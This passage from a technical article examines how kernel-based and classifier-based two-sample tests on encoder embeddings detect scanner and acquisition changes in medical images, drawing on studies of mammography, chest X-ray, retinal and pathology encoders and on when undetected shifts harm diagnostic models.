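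Here $\|\mu\|^2$ measures the class features, $d_{\text{irr}}$ the other content, $\|\delta_c\|^2$ the common displacement and $d_{\text{noise}}$ the noise. Suppose $\|\mu\|^2 = 20$, $d_{\text{irr}} = 80$, $d_{\text{noise}} = 100$ and $\|\delta_c\|^2 = 0$. As $s$ goes from 0 to 1, the spread between classes halves from 0.2 to 0.1 and the spread within them rises from 0.8 to 0.9, but the mean is zero before and after.

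The measured spread within classes also fell. In the model, a sizeable common displacement causes this, so the mean probably moved in those experiments, and comparing means could have detected at least the severe corruptions.

A Gaussian kernel also responds to changes in spread, but mainly in wide directions. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) gives a formula for the squared MMD when the standard deviation changes in only one direction. If the standard deviation of a wide direction in the constructed embedding doubles from 1 to 2, the squared MMD is about 0.0009, or three standard deviations of the null distribution with 500 images in each sample. If that of the narrow direction doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, the squared MMD is about 0.000000007, which is too small to detect. In the second case, the best possible probe could still classify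 66% of images correctly, and a linear probe at most 58%.

Engineers lose little by using the more general kernel. Ramdas and colleagues show that, in high dimensions, the Gaussian-kernel test has the same power against a difference in means as a test built for means alone. An engineer who expects corruption can also test the average pairwise similarity within the window directly, but each test then needs a stricter threshold to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

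### Using a trained classifier as the test

The monitor can also learn the direction of the change. It trains a classifier to distinguish reference images from incoming ones, using half of each set, and raises an alarm if accuracy on the remaining images is clearly above 50%.

In the constructed example, a linear discriminant trained on 250 images from each side would classify about 97% of the remaining 500 correctly, and anything above 54% would be significant. It detects the shift because it estimates the covariance and gives a large weight to the direction with little variance. The ideal weight is $0.2/0.05^2$, or 80, on that coordinate and zero on the others. A classifier trained with a strong penalty on large weights could miss the shift, so the embeddings should be scaled first.

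Splitting the window leaves fewer images for the test, and the classifier may need more training images than one half provides to detect a subtle change. As with a probe, all images of one patient must be in the same half. The classifier also has to be retrained for each window, which Roschewitz and colleagues considered impractical for continuous monitoring. They chose MMD even though Koch and colleagues had earlier found it less accurate than classifier-based tests in a benchmark on retinal photographs.

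A probe trained in advance avoids the repeated training. The engineer simulates the expected change, trains the probe once and freezes it. The monitor then compares the average probe score of incoming images with that of the reference set. In the example, ten images in each set would put the two averages almost nine standard errors apart. However, the frozen probe measures change along only one direction and is unreliable for changes nobody has simulated, as Rashtchian and colleagues' results showed, so it should supplement, not replace, a general test.

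Liu and colleagues prove that a classifier test is an MMD test whose kernel depends only on which side of the decision boundary each image falls. That kernel treats a confident answer and a near guess alike, which adds noise. Comparing average classifier scores instead of accuracies keeps the information about confidence, and in their experiments this usually detected more shifts.

### A kernel that includes the raw input

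Liu and colleagues' own test learns more than a single score. It trains a network $\phi_\omega$ to extract features that make the two sets easy to separate, and then runs an MMD test with the kernel

$$k(x,y)=\big[(1-\epsilon)\,\kappa(\phi_\omega(x),\phi_\omega(y))+\epsilon\big]\,q(x,y).$$

The Gaussian kernel $\kappa$ measures the similarity of the two images' features, and a second Gaussian kernel, $q$, measures the similarity of the raw inputs. The number $\epsilon$ is between 0 and 1. Training on one part of the data adjusts the network, $\epsilon$ and both kernel widths to maximise the test's estimated power. A permutation test on the rest then gives the p-value.

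The factor $q$ matters if the features ignore a change. The kernel is the sum of $(1-\epsilon)\kappa q$ and $\epsilon q$, and squared MMD adds across such a sum:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2_k=(1-\epsilon)\,\mathrm{MMD}^2_{\kappa q}+\epsilon\,\mathrm{MMD}^2_q\;\ge\;\epsilon\,\mathrm{MMD}^2_q.$$

The Gaussian kernel $q$ is characteristic, so the last term is positive whenever the image distributions differ, whatever the network does. If the network maps every image to the same features, $\kappa$ is always 1 and the test becomes an ordinary Gaussian-kernel test on pixels. This is consistent with the earlier proof about strict blind spots because the pixels bypass the encoder. For the test to detect a change, the pixels must also bypass any preprocessing that deletes it.

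Using only $\kappa(\phi(x),\phi(y))$ as the kernel gives no such guarantee. Liu and colleagues warn that the success of a test using features from another task depends entirely on whether those features suit the difference in question. The same applies to any monitor with a frozen encoder.

A positive value can still be too small to detect. An image has thousands of pixels, and the differences between patients can hide a small change in them, just as the wide directions did in the embedding. The detection rates below are at the 5% level and include rates for a Gaussian kernel with a tuned width on the raw data, which is roughly the fallback that $q$ provides.

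| Comparison | Samples a side in the test | Classifier accuracy (%) | Average classifier score (%) | Gaussian kernel on raw data (%) | Deep kernel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real and generated digits | 200 | 19 | 23 | 19 | 56 |
| Real and generated digits | 400 | 65 | 71 | 36 | 100 |
| Two test sets of small photographs | 1,031 | 45 | 53 | 32 | 74 |
| Particle collisions with and without Higgs bosons | 3,000 | 26 | 40 | 38 | 40 |

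The deep kernel was clearly best on images but had no significant advantage over the average classifier score or the Gaussian kernel on the collision data. To measure what the raw input contributes, Liu and colleagues also trained a version with $\kappa$ alone, without $q$. Averaged over four datasets, the complete kernel detected 76% of differences and this version detected 73%.

That comparison probably understates the value of $q$ for an encoder with strong invariances, because both versions used a network trained to find the difference and none of the experiments used features trained to ignore it. An engineer could keep the monitor's frozen encoder as $\phi_\omega$ and tune only $\epsilon$ and the two widths, which takes far less training, but would need to test the gain on simulated changes.

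Like the classifier, the full method has to be trained again for every window, because it must relearn the kernel. Liu and colleagues derive a bound on statistical power that is highest when the number of images used for training grows roughly as the 3/4 power of the total. With large windows, most images should therefore be used for the test. Comparing all pairs of images also takes more computation than scoring them one by one, although the total running times hardly differed in their experiments.

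## How often encoder-based tests detect real scanner changes

The constructed example shows that a kernel test can miss a change that a probe detects easily, but measuring how often this happens requires experiments with real scanners. In the shift-identification study, Roschewitz and colleagues changed the mix of scanners and counted how often the same MMD test detected the change with each of several encoders.

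### Simulating a new mix of scanners

The study used four image collections, with a task model for each.

| Collection | Images | What the task model predicts | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| PadChest | Chest X-rays from two scanners | Pneumonia | Share of each scanner, share of women |
| RSNA Pneumonia | Chest X-rays | Pneumonia | Share of women |
| EMBED | Mammograms from six scanners | Breast density, in four classes | Mix of scanners |
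| RETINA | Retinal photographs from India, France and the United States | Diabetic retinopathy that needs referral | Share of each source collection |

In all four, they also varied how common each diagnosis or density class was.

For each change, the researchers drew a reference set from the validation images and a test set with the altered mix from the test images. They repeated the draw and the test 200 times, and the detection rate is the share of repetitions in which the test detected a shift. With 200 repetitions, a rate near 80% is accurate to within about 6 percentage points.

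They compared five encoders, all with the ResNet-50 design:

- one with random weights
- one trained on ImageNet labels
- the task model's own encoder
- one trained on ImageNet photographs with SimCLR
- one trained with SimCLR on the same kind of medical image as the test set

For the retinal photographs, they added RetFound, a masked autoencoder trained on a large set of retinal images.

A change in the mix of scanners is harder to detect than a complete replacement, and the difference is easy to calculate. Let $A_\phi$ and $B_\phi$ be the embedding distributions of two scanners, and let the second scanner's share of the images rise from $p$ to $q$. The embedding distribution then changes by $(q-p)(B_\phi-A_\phi)$. MMD is a difference of averages, so this factor carries through:

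$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P_\phi,Q_\phi)=(q-p)^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(A_\phi,B_\phi).$$

If the share rises from 40% to 60%, the squared MMD is 4% of its value for a complete switch. The statistic, measured in null standard deviations, grows in proportion to the number of images, so the test needs about 25 times as many images in each set to match the power it has for a complete switch. The same holds for a hospital with five identical, equally busy machines if the manufacturer updates the software on only one.

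### What the tests detected

The study also tested the task model's outputs directly, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for each class to compare the predicted probabilities in the reference and test sets. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.

With 250 mammography exams in the test set, the output test detected 25% of the acquisition shifts. The embedding tests detected at least 80%, except with the random encoder.

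The test on the task model's own encoder was among the embedding tests that reached 80%. The input to that model's final layer therefore contained enough information to reveal the change of scanner, but the model's predictions hardly showed it. A developer who can read the layer before the output could detect many scanner changes without a second network. The same encoder was a poor choice for other changes. On chest X-rays, it was worse than the SimCLR encoders at detecting a change in the share of women. The output test detected fewer than 5% of those changes, which is no better than its false-alarm rate.

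The SimCLR encoder trained on ImageNet detected acquisition shifts especially well. For small changes and small test sets of chest X-rays and mammograms, it sometimes outperformed the SimCLR encoder trained on the same kind of image. A hospital may therefore not need to train its own encoder for monitoring.

SimCLR's advantage over label training is evidence against the simple claim that contrastive training makes a monitor miss scanner changes. But the advantage could come from the richer features that SimCLR learns overall, while the augmentations still hide part of the scanner's effect. The study can't rule this out because it did not compare SimCLR encoders trained with and without colour changes or blur. Ericsson and Gouk's three encoders allowed that comparison, but they studied photographs and ran no two-sample test.

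On the retinal photographs, the self-supervised encoders, including RetFound, all beat the label-trained ones and did not differ significantly from one another. Rashtchian and colleagues' results suggested that the masked autoencoder would do better than the others. But the retinal shifts were easy to detect, and the full procedure identified all of them with 250 images, so one good encoder had little room to beat another.

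None of the experiments compared one machine before and after a software update, and several features of the data may have made detection easier than it would be in that case. The retinal collections come from different countries and include photographs taken with phones, so they differ in much more than the camera. In their work on counterfactual images, Roschewitz and colleagues note that some PadChest images from one scanner have text printed on them, while images from the other scanner have none. An encoder could separate the two scanners by the lettering alone. Different machines may also serve different patients.

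### Combining outputs and embeddings

The ranking reversed when the researchers changed how common the disease was. The output test detected these changes best, while embedding tests caught fewer than half of them on average. A higher share of patients with pneumonia directly alters the distribution of predicted probabilities but shifts the embeddings only slightly compared with the other differences between patients.

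Roschewitz and colleagues therefore combined the two. Their detector runs one Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for each of the $C$ classes and one MMD test on self-supervised embeddings. It raises an alarm if any of the $C+1$ p-values falls below $0.05/(C+1)$, a Bonferroni correction that keeps the overall false-alarm rate at about 5% or less. The mammography model has four density classes, so the threshold is 0.01. The permutation test needs at least 100 shuffles to return a p-value below 0.01.

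Each test loses some power under the stricter threshold, but the combined detector still performed best overall. With 1,000 test images, it detected nearly every kind of shift more than 80% of the time. On test sets without any shift, the false alarm rate stayed near 5%, except in the mammography output test, where it was somewhat higher. The researchers attribute this to some density classes being rare, so their numbers can vary noticeably between small random samples.

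After an alarm, a second stage looks for the cause:

1. Estimate from the task model's outputs how common each class is in the new images.
2. Resample the reference set so that it has the same class proportions.
3. Repeat the embedding test. If the difference is no longer significant, attribute the alarm to the change in disease frequency.
4. If the difference persists, the images themselves have changed. Repeat the output test to find out whether disease frequency has changed as well.

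With 500 test images, or 250 mammography exams, this procedure correctly identified acquisition shifts 89% of the time on average. It was less reliable when the scanner mix and the disease frequency changed together. With 1,000 images, it identified both causes 77% of the time on PadChest, 79% on EMBED and 100% on the retinal photographs.

A scanner change can move the task model's outputs much as a change in disease frequency does, which can make the estimate in step 1 inaccurate. The procedure also can't distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients, since both change the images. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding information such as patients' age and sex, where the hospital records it.

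### Why a scanner change is not a colour jitter

SimCLR's augmentations include strong colour and brightness changes, yet tests using its encoders detected most scanner changes. This may be partly because X-rays and mammograms are grey. Changing hue or saturation, or converting to greyscale, has no effect on a grey image, so only brightness, contrast and blur remain of SimCLR's standard appearance changes.

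Brightness and contrast adjustments replace each pixel value $x$ by $ax+b$, apart from clipping. A scanner's processing software can apply a curve instead. Suppose new software replaces $x$ by $x^{0.8}$, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Black and white don't change, but a mid-grey of 0.5 becomes 0.57. No choice of $a$ and $b$ does this, because keeping both 0 and 1 fixed requires $a=1$ and $b=0$, which leaves every pixel unchanged.

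Software can also process different parts of an image differently, for example by sharpening the edge of the breast while smoothing noise in the tissue. A new detector can change the grain and resolution. Random adjustments to the whole image imitate these effects poorly.

The contrastive loss can reward an encoder for recording the scanner. In ordinary SimCLR, both views of a mammogram come from the same scanner, while many of the negatives may come from others. In the EMBED training data, one scanner supplies about 90% of the images and each of the others less than 5%. If a mammogram comes from a scanner that supplies 2%, an encoder that records the scanner can distinguish it from about 98% of its negatives. The scanner is content in von Kügelgen and colleagues' terms, because ordinary SimCLR's augmentations don't change it.

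A monitor may still miss a particular scanner change. In Ericsson and Gouk's tests, colour augmentations reduced sensitivity to sharpening. Similarly, training an encoder with brightness and contrast augmentations could hide much of a gentle tone curve, even if they don't match it exactly.

### Training an encoder to ignore the scanner

If contrastive training preserves information about the scanner because both views share it, then the encoder should retain less of it when the scanner varies between views. *Counterfactual contrastive learning* (Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) varies it by pairing real images with synthetic versions that imitate other scanners, and a longer study by the same group measured the effect on mammograms.

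The synthetic versions come from a generative model called a hierarchical variational autoencoder. The model first infers everything about a real mammogram $x$ that the scanner label doesn't explain, in the form of hidden variables $z$ and leftover pixel noise $\epsilon$. It then changes the label from $s$ to $\tilde s$ and rebuilds the image:

$$\epsilon=\frac{x-\mu(z,s)}{\sigma(z,s)},\qquad \tilde x=\mu(z,\tilde s)+\sigma(z,\tilde s)\,\epsilon.$$

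Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation that the model predicts for each pixel. Because $z$ and $\epsilon$ stay fixed, the synthetic image should show how another scanner would have recorded the same breast.

CF-SimCLR, a new version of SimCLR, pairs each real mammogram with a synthetic version that imitates a scanner chosen at random from the five in the training data. The two images in a positive pair therefore represent different scanners four times out of five. Both also go through the usual random augmentations. Encoding the scanner no longer helps the network match the two images, and it usually increases the loss.

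However, CF-SimCLR differs from SimCLR in two ways, either of which could alter what the encoder learns. It changes the positive pairs, and it adds four synthetic versions of every mammogram, which makes the training set five times as large, with equal numbers of images from each scanner. To separate the two effects, Roschewitz and colleagues trained a control, SimCLR+, on the same real and synthetic images but treated each image as independent, so both views in a positive pair came from one image and showed the same scanner.

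They next tried to identify the scanner from each encoder's embeddings of real mammograms. They took 1,000 test images per scanner, or 101 for the rarest, reduced the embeddings to 16 principal components and trained a logistic regression with five-fold cross-validation. They scored it by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies for each scanner so that common scanners don't dominate.

| Encoder | Synthetic images in training | Pairs across scanners | Scanner identified (balanced accuracy, %) |
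|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | No | No | 85 |
| SimCLR+ | Yes | No | 87 |
| CF-SimCLR | Yes | Yes | 68 |

If the classifier covered the five scanners used in pretraining, guessing would score 20%. Each score has a sampling error of roughly one percentage point, so the gap between 85% and 87% could be chance, but the drop to 68% is far too large for that. The control used the same images without pairing and left the scanner as easy to identify as before, which shows that the pairing caused the drop.

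Plots of the embeddings were consistent with this. Mammograms clustered by scanner after SimCLR and SimCLR+, but mixed much more after CF-SimCLR. The only remaining separate cluster contained images of breasts with implants.

The pairing worked even though the synthetic images were imperfect, with a classifier trained on real mammograms assigning 77% of them to the intended scanner. Further tuning raised this to 96%, and task models built on the resulting encoder improved for the rarest scanner. Roschewitz and colleagues did not report how well a classifier could identify the scanner from that encoder's output, but better synthetic images could plausibly lower that accuracy below 68%.

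The effect may also extend to scanners absent from training. Task models built on CF-SimCLR did better than those built on SimCLR on mammograms from Vietnam, at least when few labelled images were available. These mammograms were taken with two machines that were not in the training data for either the encoder or the generative model. This property is useful in a task model, but it could keep a monitor from detecting a machine that nobody anticipated.

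Other changes can be hidden in the same way. On chest X-rays, the researchers instead paired each image with a generated version showing the patient as the other sex. This narrowed the gap in pneumonia detection between men and women. A monitor built on such an encoder might miss the change in the share of women that ordinary self-supervised encoders detected well.

### How much test power the pairing might cost

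Neither study measured whether lower classifier accuracy comes with a loss of test power. The counterfactual study ran no two-sample test, and the shift-identification study did not include CF-SimCLR. The classifier's 68% accuracy is still far above chance, so the embeddings keep much of the information about the scanner.

A simplified case gives a sense of the possible cost. Suppose an embedding separates two scanners along one direction, with the same normal spread for each, and the best classifier's accuracy drops from 85% to 68%. The distance between the two averages then falls from 2.07 standard deviations to 0.94:

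$$2\,\Phi^{-1}(0.85)\approx 2.07,\qquad 2\,\Phi^{-1}(0.68)\approx 0.94.$$

The squared distance shrinks to about a fifth. If the rest of the embedding stays the same, a test that compares averages needs about five times as many images for the same power, so a window of 200 exams would grow to 1,000. But a complete switch between scanners might be so obvious that a fifth of the signal is enough to detect it.

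The real loss could be larger or smaller than this. The 68% comes from a classifier choosing among five scanners, and it doesn't show which pairs became harder to separate. The classifier also used only 16 principal components. Pairing may have moved some traces of the scanner into directions with less variance, where a classifier on the full embedding could still find them. A monitor that keeps only the leading components would also miss them.

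Roschewitz and colleagues published the code for both studies, and both use EMBED. An engineer could therefore run the missing test by replacing the ordinary encoder with CF-SimCLR and counting the alarms again.

### A retinal benchmark that ranked MMD last

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens ranked shift detectors differently in a 2024 benchmark for models that grade diabetic retinopathy. According to Roschewitz and colleagues, tests based on a trained classifier and tests on the task model's outputs both detected the shifts in that benchmark, given enough images. MMD tests were less accurate than either.

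The result for classifiers doesn't conflict with the shift-identification study, which left classifier tests out, and it is what the constructed example would suggest.

The findings on output tests conflict. Roschewitz and colleagues found them substantially worse than most embedding tests at detecting acquisition shifts, including on retinal photographs. The choice of encoder could explain the conflict. In their experiments, the same MMD test missed many more shifts when they replaced the self-supervised encoder with a label-trained or random one. A benchmark that ran MMD on weaker features would therefore understate how well the test can detect shifts.

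The kind of shift could matter just as much. Output tests work well when a shift changes the share of patients with the disease or how the model grades them. If many of the shifts in Koch and colleagues' benchmark had these effects, output tests would have had an advantage that they lack when only the camera changes. Differences in the kernel could also contribute.

These explanations are conjectures that Roschewitz and colleagues do not test. Checking them would require running both kinds of test on the same retinal shifts with the same encoders. Until someone does that, neither ranking establishes how well MMD performs in general.

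### Hospital signatures in pathology encoders

Pathology studies have produced much more evidence on what encoders reveal about the source of an image, although most did not use a two-sample test. Laboratories cut tissue into thin slices, stain them and scan them at high magnification. Pathology foundation models are large encoders trained on small patches of these scans, usually with self-supervision.

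Pathology encoders retain information about which hospital an image came from. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) trained logistic regressions on ten encoders' embeddings of 2,000 patches, which covered five kinds of cancer from five medical centres. The classifiers identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy, compared with 25% for always choosing the most common centre. Accuracy for the type of cancer was only 69% to 83%. Each slide supplied ten patches. If patches from the same slide were in both the training and validation sets, part of the accuracy for centres could come from recognising individual slides.

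A smaller encoder, built to be more robust, revealed the centre only 69% of the time. It was also much worse at recognising cancer types, at 49%, so generally weak features may explain some of the difference.

For a kernel test, the distances between embeddings are more informative than the accuracy of a trained classifier. de Jong and colleagues examined the 50 nearest neighbours of each patch and computed

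$$R_{50}=\frac{\text{number of neighbours with the same type of cancer}}{\text{number of neighbours from the same centre}},$$

summed over all patches. A value below 1 means that neighbours share a medical centre more often than a type of cancer. The lowest value among the ten encoders was 0.74, for Phikon-v2, and only Virchow2 exceeded 1, at 1.2. The centre therefore has a strong effect on the distances that MMD uses, and a test on most of these embeddings should readily detect images from a new hospital.

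*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) later found similar results with more encoders, as all 20 it evaluated had deficits in robustness to non-biological features. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), in its account of the earlier results, reports that combining stain normalisation with a statistical correction of the embeddings did not eliminate the loss of performance across medical centres.

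However, a hospital's signature reflects its stain, slice thickness and patients as well as its scanner, so an encoder could identify all five centres from their stains and still miss a new scanner.

### The same slides on five scanners

In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) scanned the same 384 breast cancer slides on five devices to separate the scanner's effect from differences in tissue, stain and patients. They compared 14 encoders and represented each slide by the average embedding of its patches.

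Most of the encoders trained on images alone placed slides from different scanners in visibly separate clusters. Two image-text encoders, CONCH and CONCHv1.5, mixed slides from different scanners much more. Two of the five scanners were the same Hamamatsu model, and nearly all the encoders placed their scans close together. Only Virchow separated them, slightly for single patches and more clearly for whole slides.

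Monitors can use the difference between patches and slides in Virchow. Averaging the embeddings of a slide's patches cancels much of the variation between pieces of tissue but keeps any displacement the scanner adds to all of them. A test on slide averages may therefore detect a scanner change that a test on the same number of single patches would miss.

Thiringer and colleagues also checked whether each slide's nearest neighbour among another scanner's images was the same slide. A random choice would be right once in 384 times. Between a Grundium and a Philips scanner, the match rate was 81.8% with CONCHv1.5 and 25.8% with Phikon-v2. In Phikon-v2, the change of scanner often outweighed the differences between patients.

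It would be a mistake to read these rates as a ranking of monitors. Suppose the second scanner adds the same vector $\delta$ to every embedding. The squared distance from a slide $h$ on the first scanner to a slide $h'$ on the second becomes

$$\|h-(h'+\delta)\|^2=\|h-h'\|^2+2\,(h'-h)^\top\delta+\|\delta\|^2.$$

If $\delta$ is perpendicular to all the differences between slides, the middle term is zero. The last term is the same for every candidate, so every slide is still matched correctly, however large $\delta$ is. The match rate is then 100%, even though MMD would easily detect a large $\delta$. A high match rate is a good sign for a task model that compares patients, but it doesn't show that a monitor would miss the scanner change.

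Small distances alone can also mislead. The embeddings of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet moved the least between scanners by cosine distance, but the model had one of the lowest match rates. Its embeddings of all the slides lay close together, so a small movement could still be large compared with the differences between patients.

The results for CONCH reverse the pattern from consumer cameras, where image-text encoders generally revealed more about processing than self-supervised ones. Thiringer and colleagues suggest that more diverse training data made the two image-text encoders robust. CONCH was trained on more than a million images and captions from medical publications.

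CONCHv1.5 allows a closer comparison because it started from the weights of UNI, a self-supervised encoder, and was then trained to match images with text. UNI's embeddings were among those that changed most between scanners, while CONCHv1.5's were among those that changed least. We would expect this if training on captions discards details that captions omit. But the further training also used new images, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the captions.

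An encoder's size and age did not reliably predict its sensitivity to the scanner. UNI2-h, H-Optimus-1 and Virchow2 were not consistently less affected than their predecessors. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, by contrast, cites a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training data and robustness to differences between medical centres. Both findings can be true, because more training data may expose an encoder to many stains but only a few kinds of scanner.

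### Encoders that lose their scanner signature

Developers now treat these signatures as a defect and are working to remove them. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) presents a method that continues contrastive training on matching tissue patches from several scanners and stains. The method resembles counterfactual pairing but uses real scans instead of synthetic ones. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned ten encoders, including Phikon-v2 and Midnight-12k, whose fine-tuned versions it named Phaet and Mascaret.

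When a monitor's encoder is replaced with its robust version, detection rates measured with the old weights no longer apply. The new weights may need a larger window to detect the same scanner change.

Training can make a task model robust to scanner changes without changing the encoder. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) used 323 lung cancer specimens scanned on six devices to develop an additional loss that makes a task model's predictions agree across scanners. Thiringer and colleagues point out that this loss acts only while the task model is learning from the embeddings, so the embeddings stay as sensitive to the scanner as before. They regard that as a weakness, but it lets a hospital use one frozen encoder both for a task model that resists scanner changes and for a monitor that can still detect them.

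## Checking whether a missed change harms the task model

Detection rates show which scanner changes set off an alarm, but the risk to patients also depends on how a change affects the task model. This gives four cases, because a change can be detected or missed, and it can harm the model or not.

| | Task model gets worse | Task model does not get worse |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Detected and harmful: a useful warning | Detected and harmless: a false alarm in practice |
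| No alarm | Missed and harmful: the damage continues unnoticed | Missed and harmless: nobody needs to act |

A change is dangerous only if it harms the task model and the detector misses it. A harmless change that is detected still takes up staff time, and people who investigate many such alarms may start to ignore them. These alarms are statistically correct because the images have changed, but *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) counts them as false positives when comparing detectors, and a hospital would probably do the same.

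Shift detectors raise such alarms because harm concerns only part of the data. Let $M$ be the set of image-label pairs that the task model gets wrong, and let $P$ and $Q$ here describe images together with their labels. The error rate is $P(M)$ before the change and $Q(M)$ after it, so the harm is

$$Q(M)-P(M).$$

A shift detector also responds to differences outside $M$, where most images lie if the model is accurate. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) uses this argument to explain its results on tables of bank, credit, census and hospital data. On four datasets where accuracy had not dropped materially, every detector that did not account for harm, including MMD, still detected the shift, with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.9. The study set its threshold for a material drop at 4.84 percentage points, based on a bound on sampling error with 1,280 examples. A hospital might consider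 a smaller drop harmful, so it has to set its own threshold before sorting changes into the four cases.

### One change of hospital, two task models

Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, found both kinds of detected change in one experiment. Their task model, PathGen-CLIP, classifies a tissue patch by comparing its embedding with those of two phrases, one describing tumour tissue and the other normal tissue. The reference images came from three hospitals that used the same type of scanner. The new images came from two hospitals, one with a Hamamatsu scanner and the other with a Philips scanner. Staining also differed between hospitals.

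The size of a detected shift was a poor predictor of harm to the task model at two new hospitals. The researchers drew 20 batches of 5,000 patches from each, and for both hospitals the MMD score was about 25 times as large as for batches from the reference hospitals. The model's area under the ROC curve fell by about 0.25 at the Hamamatsu hospital but rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the Philips hospital, where the Mahalanobis distance was about twice as large as at Hamamatsu.

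Harm also depends on the task model. In their 2023 study, Roschewitz and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on patches from the three reference hospitals and tested it on patches from the same five hospitals. It was still good at ranking tumour patches above normal ones at both new hospitals, including the one where PathGen-CLIP failed. But the balance between its sensitivity and specificity shifted, so the change was not entirely harmless to the ResNet-50 either.

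### When the task model uses the monitor's encoder

In some systems, the task model is a fixed head $g$ on the same frozen encoder $\phi$ that the monitor uses, so its output for an image $x$ is $g(\phi(x))$. If a change $t$ leaves every embedding identical, then

$$g(\phi(t(x)))=g(\phi(x)).$$

The monitor cannot detect this change, but the change also cannot alter the task model's outputs, so it is harmless as long as the correct labels stay the same.

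Encoders trained to ignore the scanner come close to this situation. Roschewitz and colleagues found that their counterfactual pairing made task models more robust to scanner differences with both SimCLR and DINOv2. In the DINOv2 version, one of the two large crops and four of the eight small ones come from the synthetic image.

This protection disappears if the task model processes the pixels with different weights from the encoder's. Its output $f(x)$ is then not computed from $\phi(x)$, so $f(t(x))$ can differ greatly from $f(x)$ even if $\phi(t(x))=\phi(x)$. The danger is greatest in this case, which arises, for example, when a hospital buys a closed diagnostic product and monitors it with a public encoder.

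A monitor can miss a change that harms the task model even when both encoders come from the same pretraining. In *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision*, Azizi, Culp and colleagues (2022) start with an encoder trained on labelled photographs, continue with SimCLR on unlabelled medical images, and then fine-tune the encoder with labels for each medical task. This improved diagnosis in new clinical settings across several kinds of imaging. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so a hospital that monitors such a model with the encoder from before fine-tuning is using a different network. If SimCLR taught the encoder to ignore colour, and colour helps with the diagnosis, fine-tuning may make the task model sensitive to colour again while the monitor's encoder still ignores it. Differences in preprocessing can also make the task model respond to a change that the monitor misses,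 even when the weights are the same.

### Harm that a shared encoder still allows

The argument holds only if each image keeps its own embedding. An unchanged distribution of embeddings is not enough. In the earlier example, embeddings are spread evenly between −1 and 1. If the head's output depends only on the embedding, and it diagnoses disease whenever the embedding is positive, a change that flips every sign reverses every diagnosis but leaves the distributions of embeddings and diagnoses the same. A real scanner is unlikely to cause such a change, but because it is possible, a strict blind spot does not guarantee safety even with a shared encoder.

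A more realistic problem is a small displacement of the embeddings that moves images across the decision threshold. For a linear head with weights $w$, moving an embedding by $\delta$ changes the score by $w^\top\delta$, which can be large even if $\delta$ is small compared with the usual distances between image embeddings.

The constructed embedding has 31 wide directions and one narrow direction, whose standard deviation is 0.05. If the head flags an image when its value in the narrow direction exceeds 0.1, it flags 2.3% of images before the software update. The update adds 0.2 to that value, so the head then flags 97.7% of them. With 500 images in each set, the MMD test detects the update only about 29% of the time. The head can respond strongly to a change that the test usually misses because training adjusts the head's weights to the diagnosis, while the kernel weights all directions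 equally. Sharing an encoder with the test therefore doesn't guarantee that the head is safe from a missed change, unless the encoder is exactly invariant to that change.

Guan and Zhou's results show predictions moving towards a decision boundary in real images. They measured confidence as twice the average distance of the predicted tumour probability from 0.5, which gives 0 for complete uncertainty and 1 for complete certainty. Confidence fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the hospital where performance dropped and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the other. They suggest using this measure to warn of harm without labels. The evidence comes from only two hospitals, though, since each hospital's 20 batches are samples of the same collection. The measure would also miss the harm if a model became confidently wrong.

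A change in the relation between images and labels can also cause harm. If a screening programme starts referring patients with milder retinopathy, the photographs, embeddings and model outputs stay the same, but the model misses patients who now qualify for referral. Roschewitz and colleagues list such annotation changes among the shifts that their 2023 correction method does not address. No monitor that uses only images can detect these changes, whichever encoder it uses. Detecting them requires new labels, or at least a record of the policy change.

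### Embedding movement and accuracy in CLIP and DINOv2

A monitor on the task model's own encoder would be useful despite these exceptions if small movements of the embedding usually did little harm and large ones did more. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this relation in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*. They applied nine kinds of alteration to photographs, each at five evenly spaced strengths, and embedded the results with four versions of CLIP and two of DINOv2.

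One of their measures is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all versions of an image:

$$R(x)=\min_c\max_k\|\phi(x_k)-c\|.$$

Here $x_k$ is the image altered at strength $k$, and $c$ is the centre of the ball. $R$ is 0 if the embedding never moves, and it cannot exceed 1 because all embeddings have length 1.

The researchers measured how far embeddings moved for all six encoders, but they measured classification accuracy for only two. For CLIP, they used zero-shot classification, which compares image embeddings with embeddings of the class names and requires no training on labelled images. For DINOv2, they trained a linear layer on the embeddings. The table shows the drop in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the strengths of each alteration. Food101 is a dataset of food photographs.

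| Alteration | CLIP, ImageNet | DINOv2, ImageNet | CLIP, Food101 | DINOv2, Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Brightness | 2.1 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.4 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Fog | 2.4 | 0.5 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| JPEG compression | 3.3 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Elastic distortion | 4.9 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Frost | 7.0 | 3.0 | 12.7 | 9.1 |
| Defocus | 8.3 | 4.4 | 10.3 | 7.1 |
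| Glass blur | 9.4 | 3.7 | 9.1 | 6.8 |

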